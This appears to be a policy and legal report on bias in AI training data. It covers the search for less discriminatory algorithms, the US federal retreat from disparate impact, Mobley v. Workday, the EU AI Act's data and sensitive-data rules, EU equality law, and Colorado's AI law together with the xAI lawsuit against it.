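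*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke, Kim and colleagues, 2024) argues that less discriminatory alternatives exist "in nearly all cases" where an algorithm has a disparate impact, and that businesses should have to make reasonable efforts to find them. That duty would shift much of the search from the person suing, who rarely has access to the employer's data, to the company that builds the model.

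*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) gives lenders a way to carry out such a search. For simple linear models, the method either finds an alternative that reduces disparity without worsening performance or proves that none exists. The proof covers only the kind of model and the data that the lender searched, so a more complex model, or one with better features, might still do better.

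*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) points to a problem with comparing models on old data. Once everyone knows which of the 200 applicants were qualified, a lawyer could write a rule that selects only qualified people, in equal numbers from each group. An employer could not use that rule to judge the next 200. A fair comparison needs data that neither model has seen, and even then the gap between two models may be partly due to chance. Laufer and colleagues conclude that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory algorithm will work, and that courts will have to judge what is reasonable. They also identify mathematical and computational limits on a company's search for such an algorithm, but give evidence that these limits are weak.

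It is also hard to say how long a company should search, since one more attempt might always find a better model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes that a company keep training models until the expected reduction in disparate impact is too small to justify another attempt, and offers a procedure for showing that the search was sufficient. Someone still has to decide how much a given reduction is worth, and regulators have given mixed signals about cost. The US housing department, for instance, has said that an alternative is not ruled out simply because it costs somewhat more.

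### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Much of this research assumed that federal agencies would press companies to look for alternatives. Since 2025 they have been doing the opposite.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions. The ruling strengthened the view that nearly any race-based decision needs exceptional justification, though the case did not concern hiring, algorithms or training data. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026) through Executive Order 14281 (Clark Hill, *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines*, 2026).

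Agencies then began to drop disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, the section of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes receiving federal money. The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate impact cases on the ground that they effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The consumer finance regulator had already removed the doctrine from its lending rules.

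The most detailed argument for the retreat is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which this part of the Justice Department issued on June 9 at the EEOC's request. It calls the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions by race, and uses New Haven as its main example. It keeps the three steps of a claim but makes each one harder for the worker:

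- The worker must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- The employer need only show that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and background checks count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
- The worker must prove that the alternative works equally well, including on cost. If that is "reasonably debatable", the employer wins.

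Under this standard, few claims against a hiring model would succeed. Almost any model trained on data about job performance serves some rational purpose. And if chance always leaves some doubt about which of two models is better, as Laufer and colleagues suggest, an employer could nearly always call the comparison debatable.

The Office also writes that a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance, but it accepts that refusing an equally good alternative can be evidence of discrimination. An employer that knew about both models in the example above would be in much the same position as New Haven. A rejected applicant from group A could sue if the employer chose model 2 to reduce the disparity, and a rejected applicant from group B could sue if it kept model 1.

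The Office resolves the conflict by treating disparate impact as merely a tool for detecting intentional discrimination. Justice Scalia raised this possibility in a separate opinion in *Ricci*, but added that the law arguably swept "too broadly" for that reading, because an employer could not defend itself by proving good motives. *Griggs* is also hard to reconcile with this reading, because Duke Power lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of such intent. The company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a written test on the day Title VII took effect.

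*Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a voting rights case, gives the Office better support. In it, the Supreme Court limited liability to circumstances that give rise to a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination. The Court has not applied that standard to Title VII, but the Office expects the same reasoning to apply to employment. The Office also suggests that newer cases may have undercut older decisions that allowed employers' voluntary affirmative action plans, which would weaken Bent's argument.

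The opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) confirms that workers can still bring claims under Title VII. State-law claims also remain, although a suit in federal court challenges Colorado's AI statute. An employer that stopped checking its models because of the opinion could therefore still face a private lawsuit. Former leaders of the agency called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

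The EEOC has since been removing ways to detect disparities as well as reasons to look for them. In July 2026 it voted 2 to 1 to propose ending a 60-year-old requirement that larger employers report their workforce by sex, race and ethnicity (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The agency argued that the data were unnecessary for enforcement and might promote discrimination. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

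The four-fifths rule may be withdrawn next. It is part of guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to review, which would withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines. Courts could still compare selection rates, since the 1991 Act requires proof of a disparate impact, but they would no longer have an official rule of thumb for how large a gap matters.

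### The case against Workday

The most closely watched private suit over hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued Workday in a California federal court in February 2023, alleging that the screening software it sells to employers discriminated by race, age and disability.

The first difficulty was that Workday had neither employed nor refused to employ the people suing it. The court rejected the argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be its customers' "agent", since they had plausibly handed over to it their usual task of rejecting and advancing candidates, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. This matters for training data because the company that builds a model, unlike most of its customers,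 can change how the model learns.

After two rounds of motions to dismiss, Mobley could pursue disparate impact claims based on race, disability and age, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In November 2025 the plaintiffs asked to add sex discrimination claims. The court has also conditionally certified a group action over age, which allows other older applicants to join, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026). A June 2026 ruling required Workday to face claims that its software had unlawfully screened out applicants at other companies, Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports.

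On July 6, 2026, a court denied Workday permission to immediately appeal the decision that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal law on age discrimination. This is the latest ruling listed on Law360's page for the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2023). These rulings determine who may sue and on what grounds, but not whether the software discriminated.

The age claims may be the safest from the federal retreat. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age discrimination out of its opinion because the Constitution restricts classification by age less than classification by race. The race claim is more vulnerable to the retreat. If it reaches the third step, the court may have to decide whether an equally accurate model with a smaller racial gap existed, and whether Workday could lawfully have chosen that model because of the smaller gap.

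## The EU AI Act: data "to the best extent possible, free of errors"

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, will require companies to look for racial gaps in their data and act on them before they can sell high-risk systems, such as hiring software, in the European Union. In the United States, a company that changes its hiring software's model because of a racial gap in the results may be taking a legal risk. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which changed when the Act's data duties start and what personal data developers may use to carry them out.

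### What Article 10 requires

The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system or has it developed, and then sells it or uses it under its own name. Amsterdam would have been the provider of Smart Check. A system can count as high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, welfare benefits, education and policing. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, which cover goods such as medical devices and toys. If a high-risk system does not learn from data, only its test data must meet the standard.

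Article 10(2), in the amended text on the European Commission's website, lists the practices a provider must have in place. Several relate to problems in the earlier cases. Providers must formulate their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", so the maker of the US health software would have had to acknowledge that it was using cost to stand for need. They must also identify gaps in the data, such as the unknown outcomes of applicants a lender refused.

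Point (f) requires the provider to examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The provider must take particular care where a system's outputs shape its future inputs. For instance, if a welfare model sends mostly one group's applications to investigators, next year's files will contain mostly that group's mistakes. Point (g) requires the provider to take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases it has found. Mitigating a bias means reducing it, so the provider does not have to eliminate it.

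The reference to prohibited discrimination is narrower than it seems. The EU's general directive on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation applies only to employment, while its race directive also covers goods and services. A lender whose data disadvantage older applicants may therefore have to ask whether the bias harms a fundamental right, which is a vaguer test.

Paragraph 3 sets the quality standard. Data must suit the system's purpose, be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", be complete and free of errors. A provider can meet this standard with a combination of datasets, so one skewed source is acceptable if another makes up for it. Paragraph 4 adds that the data must take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system. For example, a provider that trained a hiring model on German applicants might need more data before selling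 it in Portugal.

### Why the law no longer demands perfect data

The Commission's 2021 proposal required data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", without qualification. Industry groups and researchers objected that nobody could comply. An error rate of 0.1% still leaves 100 mistakes in a file of 100,000 records. A lender cannot make its data complete, because it cannot record whether the people it refused would have repaid. For some labels, it is unclear what would count as an error. Two Amsterdam investigators could disagree about whether a case had been "investigation-worthy" without either being wrong.

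The Council, which represents the member states, added "to the best extent possible" in its 2022 version, saying it wanted the data quality requirements to be more technically feasible. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed that data be "sufficiently representative" and "appropriately vetted for errors". The final text combines the Council's phrase with Parliament's softer wording on representativeness. The European Commission's summary of the article, which is not legally binding, leaves out both qualifications.

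The new wording also leaves more room for correcting bias. A developer who uses massaging deliberately gives some files labels that the records do not support, and some privacy techniques add random noise to data. Both would have been hard to reconcile with the 2021 text. A provider can now argue that it introduced a few errors to mitigate a bias, as paragraph 2 requires.

The phrase "to the best extent possible" makes breaches harder to prove. UK Biobank gave its volunteers blood tests, so it is clearly possible to find diabetes that medical records miss. But testing every patient whose records a hospital wants to use would be very expensive, and the Act does not specify how much a provider must be willing to spend before better data no longer count as "possible".

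### No fairness measure in the Act

Article 10 names no fairness criterion, such as equalized odds or calibration, and sets no limit on the gap between groups. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure falls to providers, standards bodies and ultimately whoever interprets EU equality law. Because the measures conflict when base rates differ between groups, a provider could choose one by which its model looks fair. Ceccon and colleagues note that nobody has settled what evidence would show that a provider had tried hard enough to find and correct bias.

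Lawmakers have good reason not to write a single measure of bias into a law that covers hiring, medicine and policing. Equal false negative rates might be a sensible aim for some systems, but in lung cancer screening they would lead doctors to scan people whom the scan is likely to harm. Providers still have to choose a measure, and the EU expects technical standards to help them.

### The missing standards

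In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for the Act, including procedures for detecting and addressing bias in datasets. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, see advantages in this approach, including legal certainty and rules that experts can update quickly.

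Two draft standards matter most for Article 10. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* describes one that defines ways to measure the representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness of datasets. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* describes the other, which covers how to assess and treat bias in data and models. Its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". That wording could let a company define bias partly by its own plans. The maker of the US health software, for instance, could have argued that its model predicted cost exactly as specified.

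The bias draft was at an early stage in mid-2025. Davenport (2025), the working group's convenor, outlined it in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The outline had sections on assessing bias in datasets and on reducing it in raw data and labels, but Davenport wrote "help welcomed" beside the section on measures of bias. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (ETUC, 2025) reports that Commission representatives attributed delays in the standards largely to a shortage of technical expertise. Both drafts were still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), although the committee had by then published a standard on quality management.

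More experts may not solve the problem. Davis and Schmidt argue that the Act hands difficult moral and political questions to organisations whose expertise is mainly technical. The committee may lack the legitimacy to answer those questions itself, but if it waits for companies, unions and campaigners to agree, it may wait indefinitely. The resulting standard could be too vague to help anyone, or too rigid for the range of systems it covers. The committee can probably define representativeness, but how large a gap between ethnic groups in hiring is acceptable is a moral and political question, and a vote among engineers would not give the answer much authority.

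The EU cited the lack of standards when it postponed the duties, which had been due to start in August 2026. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by a network of digital rights groups and allies such as Amnesty International, sets out the new timetable:

| Systems | Article 10 applies from |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
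| Public authorities, under a separate transition | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The amendment also moved machinery out of the Act's general rules and into separate safety legislation. EDRi objects to both changes and warns that the delay gives companies a reason to sell early. A system on the market before the deadline may avoid the full duties unless its provider later modifies it substantially. A hiring model that a company first sells in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without the data examination that Article 10 requires.

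### Measuring bias without knowing who people are

A provider usually needs to know people's ethnicity to check its data for ethnic bias, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle prohibits using such information. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example adapted from a real audit in the Netherlands. Students who live with their parents receive a smaller grant, so some pretend to have moved out. An agency looks for these students with a model that uses age, type of education and distance to the parents' home.

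None of these facts reveals a student's ethnicity, but together they might be a proxy for it. To find out, the agency could test how well the three facts predict ethnicity, but it would need a set of students whose ethnicity it knows. Public statistics on ethnicity by postcode would probably not help, because they describe everyone in an area, not just the students who receive grants. In the real case, the auditors lacked the sensitive data and had to test for disadvantage to broader groups instead.

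The GDPR does not block every test. Van Bekkum lists six characteristics that EU equality directives protect, and the GDPR restricts data on four of them: ethnic or racial origin, religion or belief, disability and sexual orientation. Age and gender are not on the GDPR's restricted list, and neither is nationality, which Amsterdam used in its reweighing. An organisation can sometimes ask people for explicit consent to use restricted data, but consent has to be free, and a job applicant may not feel able to refuse an employer.

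### Article 4a

The original Act dealt with this problem in Article 10(5), which allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data in order to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus replaced it with a new Article 4a. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text. Providers may use the data only where this is "strictly necessary", and must meet six conditions:

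- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when their retention period ends if that comes sooner.
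- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why nothing else would have worked.

These conditions protect privacy, but some make bias harder to find. A provider that had deleted its data on ethnicity after a correction would have to collect new data to notice if bias returned, as it did in Amsterdam's live pilot. The ban on sharing hinders outside auditors, who would have to send their tests to the provider, as the journalists did in Amsterdam. The condition about other data can become circular, because a developer who guesses ethnicity from other information would probably need real data to check the guesses, as van Bekkum notes of one such method.

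Article 4a extends the old rule's permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of any other AI system or model. The same conditions apply to them, and the article expressly does not oblige them to look for bias.

The Commission proposed this extension in November 2025, as part of a package to make the Act easier to apply. The argument for it follows from the student grant example. An employer must not discriminate, whatever its software's risk category, and it cannot check for ethnic discrimination without data on ethnicity.

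Pingen's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* reports that the EU's data protection authorities adopted a joint opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026. They accepted the extension but wanted its use strictly limited, according to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Mondaq reports that they recommended allowing it only where strictly necessary and where the possible harm from bias was "sufficiently serious". The final text requires strict necessity for everyone. It also requires that the bias be likely to harm people's health, safety or rights or to cause illegal discrimination, but it sets no minimum for how serious the harm must be.

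EDRi and its allies opposed the extension and urged Parliament to reject the whole package. They argue that the extension will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. They also doubt that pseudonymisation is enough, since recent research suggests that AI tools can easily identify the people in such records. Their strongest argument is that regulators will find it harder to notice misuse in systems outside the high-risk category, because most of the Act's requirements do not apply to them. The GDPR still applies, but an authority would have to know which systems to investigate.

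Much depends on how "strictly necessary" is interpreted, and Davenport's committee had left the old exception out of its standards partly because nobody knew how to standardise those words. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that leaving providers to interpret such terms risks inconsistent practice and weaker data protection. It adds that providers face severe fines for getting it wrong, which could lead a cautious provider to avoid collecting the data at all. Sensitive data only make it possible to measure a bias, and IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* notes that an organisation that has them may still be unable to build a system that does not discriminate.

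### What EU equality law asks

A provider that has measured a difference between groups has to decide whether the difference could amount to discrimination. Direct discrimination, such as refusing to hire a woman because of her sex, is very hard to justify. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums where accurate statistics showed different risks, so accurate data were not a sufficient defence.

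*Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) illustrates indirect discrimination with an employer that hires only people taller than 180 cm, which excludes far more women than men. The employer can defend the rule by proving that it pursues a legitimate aim, that it is necessary for that aim, and that no less harmful means would achieve it. This defence resembles the business necessity step in US law. But EU law has no general equivalent of the four-fifths rule, and courts decide case by case how large the disadvantage has to be.

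In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) call this approach "contextual equality". Judges choose which groups to compare, what evidence to accept and how large a difference must be to matter, depending on the harm and the country's history. They often rely on common sense and use no statistics. When they have used statistics, they have applied two tests that can give different results.

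The first is demographic parity. A rule fails the second, which Wachter and colleagues call negative dominance, if the protected group makes up most of the people it disadvantages. The two tests agree when the groups are the same size, as in the early cases about women and men, but not when one group is a minority. Suppose a company has 100 white and 10 Black employees, and a new rule disadvantages 10 of each. The rule passes the second test because Black employees are only half of those affected, even though it harms every Black employee and only a tenth of the white employees. Wachter and colleagues reasonably conclude that courts should abandon this test, because it protects smaller minorities less.

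Wachter and colleagues oppose automating fairness because it takes decisions away from judges. A developer who builds a fixed measure and threshold into software answers questions that EU law leaves to courts, without having been elected or appointed to do so. People whom an algorithm disadvantages may also never find out, because they cannot see what it offered to others. Wachter and colleagues therefore want software to produce standard statistics as an early warning and courts to decide what the statistics mean.

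### Conditional demographic disparity

The proposed statistic compares a group's share of accepted people with its share of refused people, first overall and then among people who are alike in some relevant way. In an invented example, a lender receives 500 applications from group A and 500 from group B, and half of all applicants have high incomes.

| | Approved: A | Approved: B | Refused: A | Refused: B | B's share of approvals | B's share of refusals |
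|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 240 | 60 | 160 | 40 | 20% | 20% |
| Low income | 30 | 70 | 70 | 330 | 70% | 82.5% |
| All applicants | 270 | 130 | 230 | 370 | 32.5% | 61.7% |

Overall, B's share of refusals exceeds its share of approvals by 29 percentage points. The gap is zero among people with high incomes and 12.5 points among those with low incomes. Each income band contains 500 people, so the average gap within the bands is about 6 points. Most of the disparity therefore reflects the fact that more members of B have low incomes. A court could then focus on the rest and ask why the lender approved 30% of low-income applicants from A but only 17.5% of those from B.

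Wachter and colleagues demonstrate the method on famous graduate admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley, which accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. In data from six departments, women made up 32% of the people admitted and 46% of those rejected. But women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. After adjusting for department, women made up 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, a small difference in their favour.

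This statistic suits Article 10 better than most fairness measures. Unlike equalized odds or predictive parity, it needs only decisions, group membership and the chosen condition. If the labels are a lender's past approvals and refusals, the lender can calculate it before training a model.

The result depends on the condition, though. Few people would object to comparing applicants to the same department. Adjusting for income is more doubtful, because if employers have underpaid members of B for years, the adjustment hides the effect of that discrimination. Wachter and colleagues leave it to the courts to choose the condition and decide how large a gap would be illegal.

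That answer is more useful to a judge than to a provider, who has to examine the data long before anyone sues. Wachter and colleagues admit that flexibility can turn into "runaway subjectivity" and favour companies that pick convenient measures. Requiring providers to explain any gap above a modest fixed threshold would reduce this risk without deciding whether the gap was illegal. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues used the COMPAS data and two other standard datasets to train models under a constraint that pushed them towards demographic parity. The method performed differently on each dataset. They conclude that an AI-assisted decision can be fair in law, depending on the case and the justification, so developers can automate part of the correction but not the legal assessment.

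### Measures that preserve inequality and measures that change it

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that many fairness measures fit EU law badly. They call a measure "bias preserving" if a model that perfectly reproduced the labels in its data would always satisfy it. A model can satisfy such a measure while reproducing whatever inequality the labels contain. Equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration are bias preserving, as are 13 of the 20 measures in a 2018 review. Both sides in the COMPAS dispute therefore relied on measures that took the arrest records as given. The paper calls measures such as demographic parity "bias transforming", because using them requires someone to decide which differences between groups may remain.

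Hardt and colleagues criticised demographic parity because it would reject a model that predicts perfectly. Wachter and colleagues see this as a reason to use it, since a model that perfectly predicts the decisions of biased managers should be rejected. They argue that EU equality law aims at substantive equality, which concerns people's real chances and not only identical treatment. In their view, if a provider knows about an existing inequality and chooses a fairness measure that preserves it, that choice may give a claimant initial evidence of discrimination, and the provider would then have to justify the difference.

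Their example is the algorithm that assigned A-level grades in England in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. It reproduced past results well, but it did this by adjusting pupils' grades to match their school's record, so strong pupils at weak schools received lower marks than they deserved.

The distinction is useful, but it has more to do with labels than with measures. In the US health programme, calibration hid the bias when researchers checked scores against cost and exposed it when they checked them against illness. Wachter and colleagues accept that the choice of measure matters less for investigating a system than for shaping decisions. They also warn against enforcing demographic parity blindly. A lender that did so might approve people who could not repay, and their bankruptcies would leave the disadvantaged group worse off.

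### The limits on positive action

A provider that tries to change existing inequality may also run into EU law on positive action, which means favouring members of a disadvantaged group to make up for their disadvantage. The Court of Justice allows it only within limits. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically gave women priority over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar rule that allowed an exception if reasons specific to an individual man justified choosing him instead. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule under which a university had to prefer a sufficiently qualified woman to a better qualified man.

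These cases concerned sex discrimination in public employment, but they suggest which corrections are risky. A hiring model that adds points to every woman's score gives women automatic priority and cannot weigh a man's individual circumstances as an official could. Replacing a bad label or collecting missing records favours nobody. Reweighing the data falls between the two in risk, much as it does in US law after the New Haven case.

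*The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) argues that fairness corrections often simply prevent discrimination, so they should not generally be classed as positive action. If managers undervalued women's applications, a correction that raises women's scores to where they should have been gives women no advantage. This argument is persuasive when a provider can show that its labels were wrong. If the labels were right and the provider still wants more equal results, the correction looks much more like a preference, and *Kalanke* becomes relevant. Article 10 requires "appropriate measures" against bias but does not explain how far these may go before they count as positive action.

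### What a provider could show, and what it would have to judge

A lender preparing a credit model for December 2027 could start by writing down why it chose its label, what the label is supposed to measure and which people are missing from the files. It could also compare its applicants with the population it expects to serve, and check a random sample of labels against original documents to estimate the error rate. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists checks of this kind, including whether the provider has looked for gaps in representation and applied fairness measures across protected groups. Its checks also include balanced sampling, which does not always produce representative data. If a minority is 5% of the population, a sample in which it makes up half is balanced but unrepresentative.

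If the lender cannot answer the question with other data, it could collect data on ethnicity under Article 4a and record why. It could then report approval rates, error rates and conditional demographic disparity for each group, along with how any correction performed on data the model had not seen. Amsterdam's experience suggests the lender should repeat the tests once the model is in use. A regulator could check nearly all of this work.

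The lender would still have to decide which groups to compare, since there may be too few files to test every combination of ethnicity, sex and age, and whether it is fair to condition the comparison on income. If the gap shrinks from 29 points to 6, it would have to judge whether 6 is small enough, or whether the model's accuracy justifies the difference. A court could later disagree with any of these decisions, even if the lender documented them all and its data contained no errors.

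## Colorado's AI law: is bias correction a distortion of accurate output?

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that, like the EU's AI Act, required developers of high-risk AI systems to look for bias and reduce it. The law never took effect. The AI company xAI and the federal government sued, arguing that correcting a model for bias can make its output less true, and the legislature replaced the law before any court had ruled on that argument. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive business practices, has since taken up the argument, proposing to treat some corrections as deceiving consumers.

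### The 2024 Act and its replacement

Senate Bill 24-205 applied to AI systems that played a substantial part in "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. Developers and the businesses that used their systems had to take reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The Act defined this as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. It named no fairness measure and set no limit on the gap between groups. It exempted systems that expanded a pool of applicants, customers or participants to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

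The Act regulated training data mainly through documentation requirements. A developer had to tell its customers how it had examined its data sources for possible biases and what it had done about them, and publish a summary of how it managed the risk of discrimination. As Cooper, Weaver and colleagues explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), businesses using a system had to assess its impact and notify the people it affected. Only Colorado's attorney general could enforce the Act, with penalties of $20,000 per violation.

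Colorado Democrats presented the law as anti-discrimination guardrails and a national first, according to Kiowa County Press' *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*. But Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations", objecting that it regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent". In August 2025 Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce it, called it "really problematic". That month the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026.

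xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. On May 14 Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. The text of the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, repeals and rewrites the whole part of the state code that contained the 2024 Act.

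The new law still covers consequential decisions, but it replaces the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination with disclosure requirements. Developers must give documentation to the businesses that use their systems. Those businesses must notify consumers and give them further information after an adverse outcome, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). Companies get 60 days' notice to fix a problem before the state acts, and the law creates no new private right to sue, according to a summary of the bill by the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026).

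Companies still have a reason to check their models for bias, because older discrimination laws continue to apply and the new law clarifies who is at fault when someone sues under them. The new law also voids any contract clause that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of the technology (Holland & Knight, 2026). A developer whose own conduct was discriminatory therefore could not use its sales contract to make the employer that bought its software pay.

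The details depend on rules that the attorney general's office drafted in August. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), the draft specifies when AI "materially influences" a decision and what counts as "meaningful human review". The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for October 26.

The lawsuit has been on hold since April 27, when a magistrate judge approved a pause that both sides wanted. The order, described on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) page, requires xAI to ask for an injunction within 28 days of Colorado adopting final rules. The state may not penalise or investigate any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court decides on that request, including violations of the replacement law. By November 16 the docket showed no request for an injunction, no answer from Colorado and no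 ruling on the constitutional claims. xAI will probably have to rewrite its complaint, because most of it challenges provisions that no longer exist.

### xAI's claim: a model's design is speech

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) relies mainly on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. It argues that developers express a view when they choose training data, write model answers and decide which outputs to reward. In its example, a model might by default name Nikola Jokić of the Denver Nuggets as the best basketball player. A developer from Oklahoma City could retrain it on selected data so that it names the local star, Shai Gilgeous-Alexander. The Supreme Court has already treated the design of video games and the curation of social media feeds as expression, and xAI wants the same protection for building a model.

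On this view, a duty to prevent disparate impact forces a developer to change its message. In its complaint, xAI expects that it would have to reweight Grok's training data, restrict the model's answers or retrain it. One method it describes is to take a sentence from the data, such as "he worked as an engineer", and add a copy with "she" in place of "he". xAI claims that such changes would deny users "statistically accurate explanations" and give them government-approved versions instead.

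In its complaint, xAI argues that the diversity exemption proves Colorado favoured one viewpoint, since the Act allowed unequal treatment for one purpose and punished it for others. A law that favours one viewpoint rarely survives in court, because the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech as little as possible. xAI says Colorado could not show this, because civil rights laws already prohibit intentional discrimination.

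The speech claim seems stronger for opinions than for predictions used to make decisions. Nobody can check who the best basketball player is, so a state that dictated the answer would be dictating an opinion. A lender's prediction that an applicant will default will turn out right or wrong, and the lender uses it to decide who gets a loan. US law has long punished employers for rejecting people because of race, even though a rejection letter consists of words.

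The Act applied only to consequential decisions, and xAI's terms for ordinary users prohibit using Grok for automated decisions of that kind. Its terms for businesses don't expressly ban this, and the complaint mentions screening CVs and processing mortgage documents as possible uses. Because the same model serves both groups, retraining Grok to screen CVs more fairly might also have changed its answers to everyone else, which gives the complaint some force. But xAI could perhaps have avoided this by changing only the standing instructions Grok receives when a business uses it for hiring. The complaint itself lists such instructions among the known ways to reduce bias.

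In a separate count, xAI challenges the disclosure duties, arguing that the First Amendment also protects a company from having to state facts it would rather keep to itself. This count matters most for the 2026 law, which consists largely of disclosure requirements. xAI had brought a similar challenge to a California law on the transparency of training data. According to Cooper and colleagues, a district court refused to block that law, and xAI's appeal was pending in April 2026. xAI's remaining claims are that Colorado's Act was too vague, regulated business outside the state and denied equal protection.

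### The Justice Department's claim: the Act required discrimination

The Justice Department argued that the Act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection in two ways. First, the Act made companies liable for unintended disparities, and so pushed them to adjust their models by race and sex until the disparities disappeared. The department warned in its complaint that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". It used "calibration" to mean something close to demographic parity, not calibration in the statistical sense.

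Second, it argued that the exemption allowed companies to discriminate on purpose in the name of diversity. Harmeet Dhillon, the head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, said in a press release that laws requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" are illegal (Justice Department, 2026).

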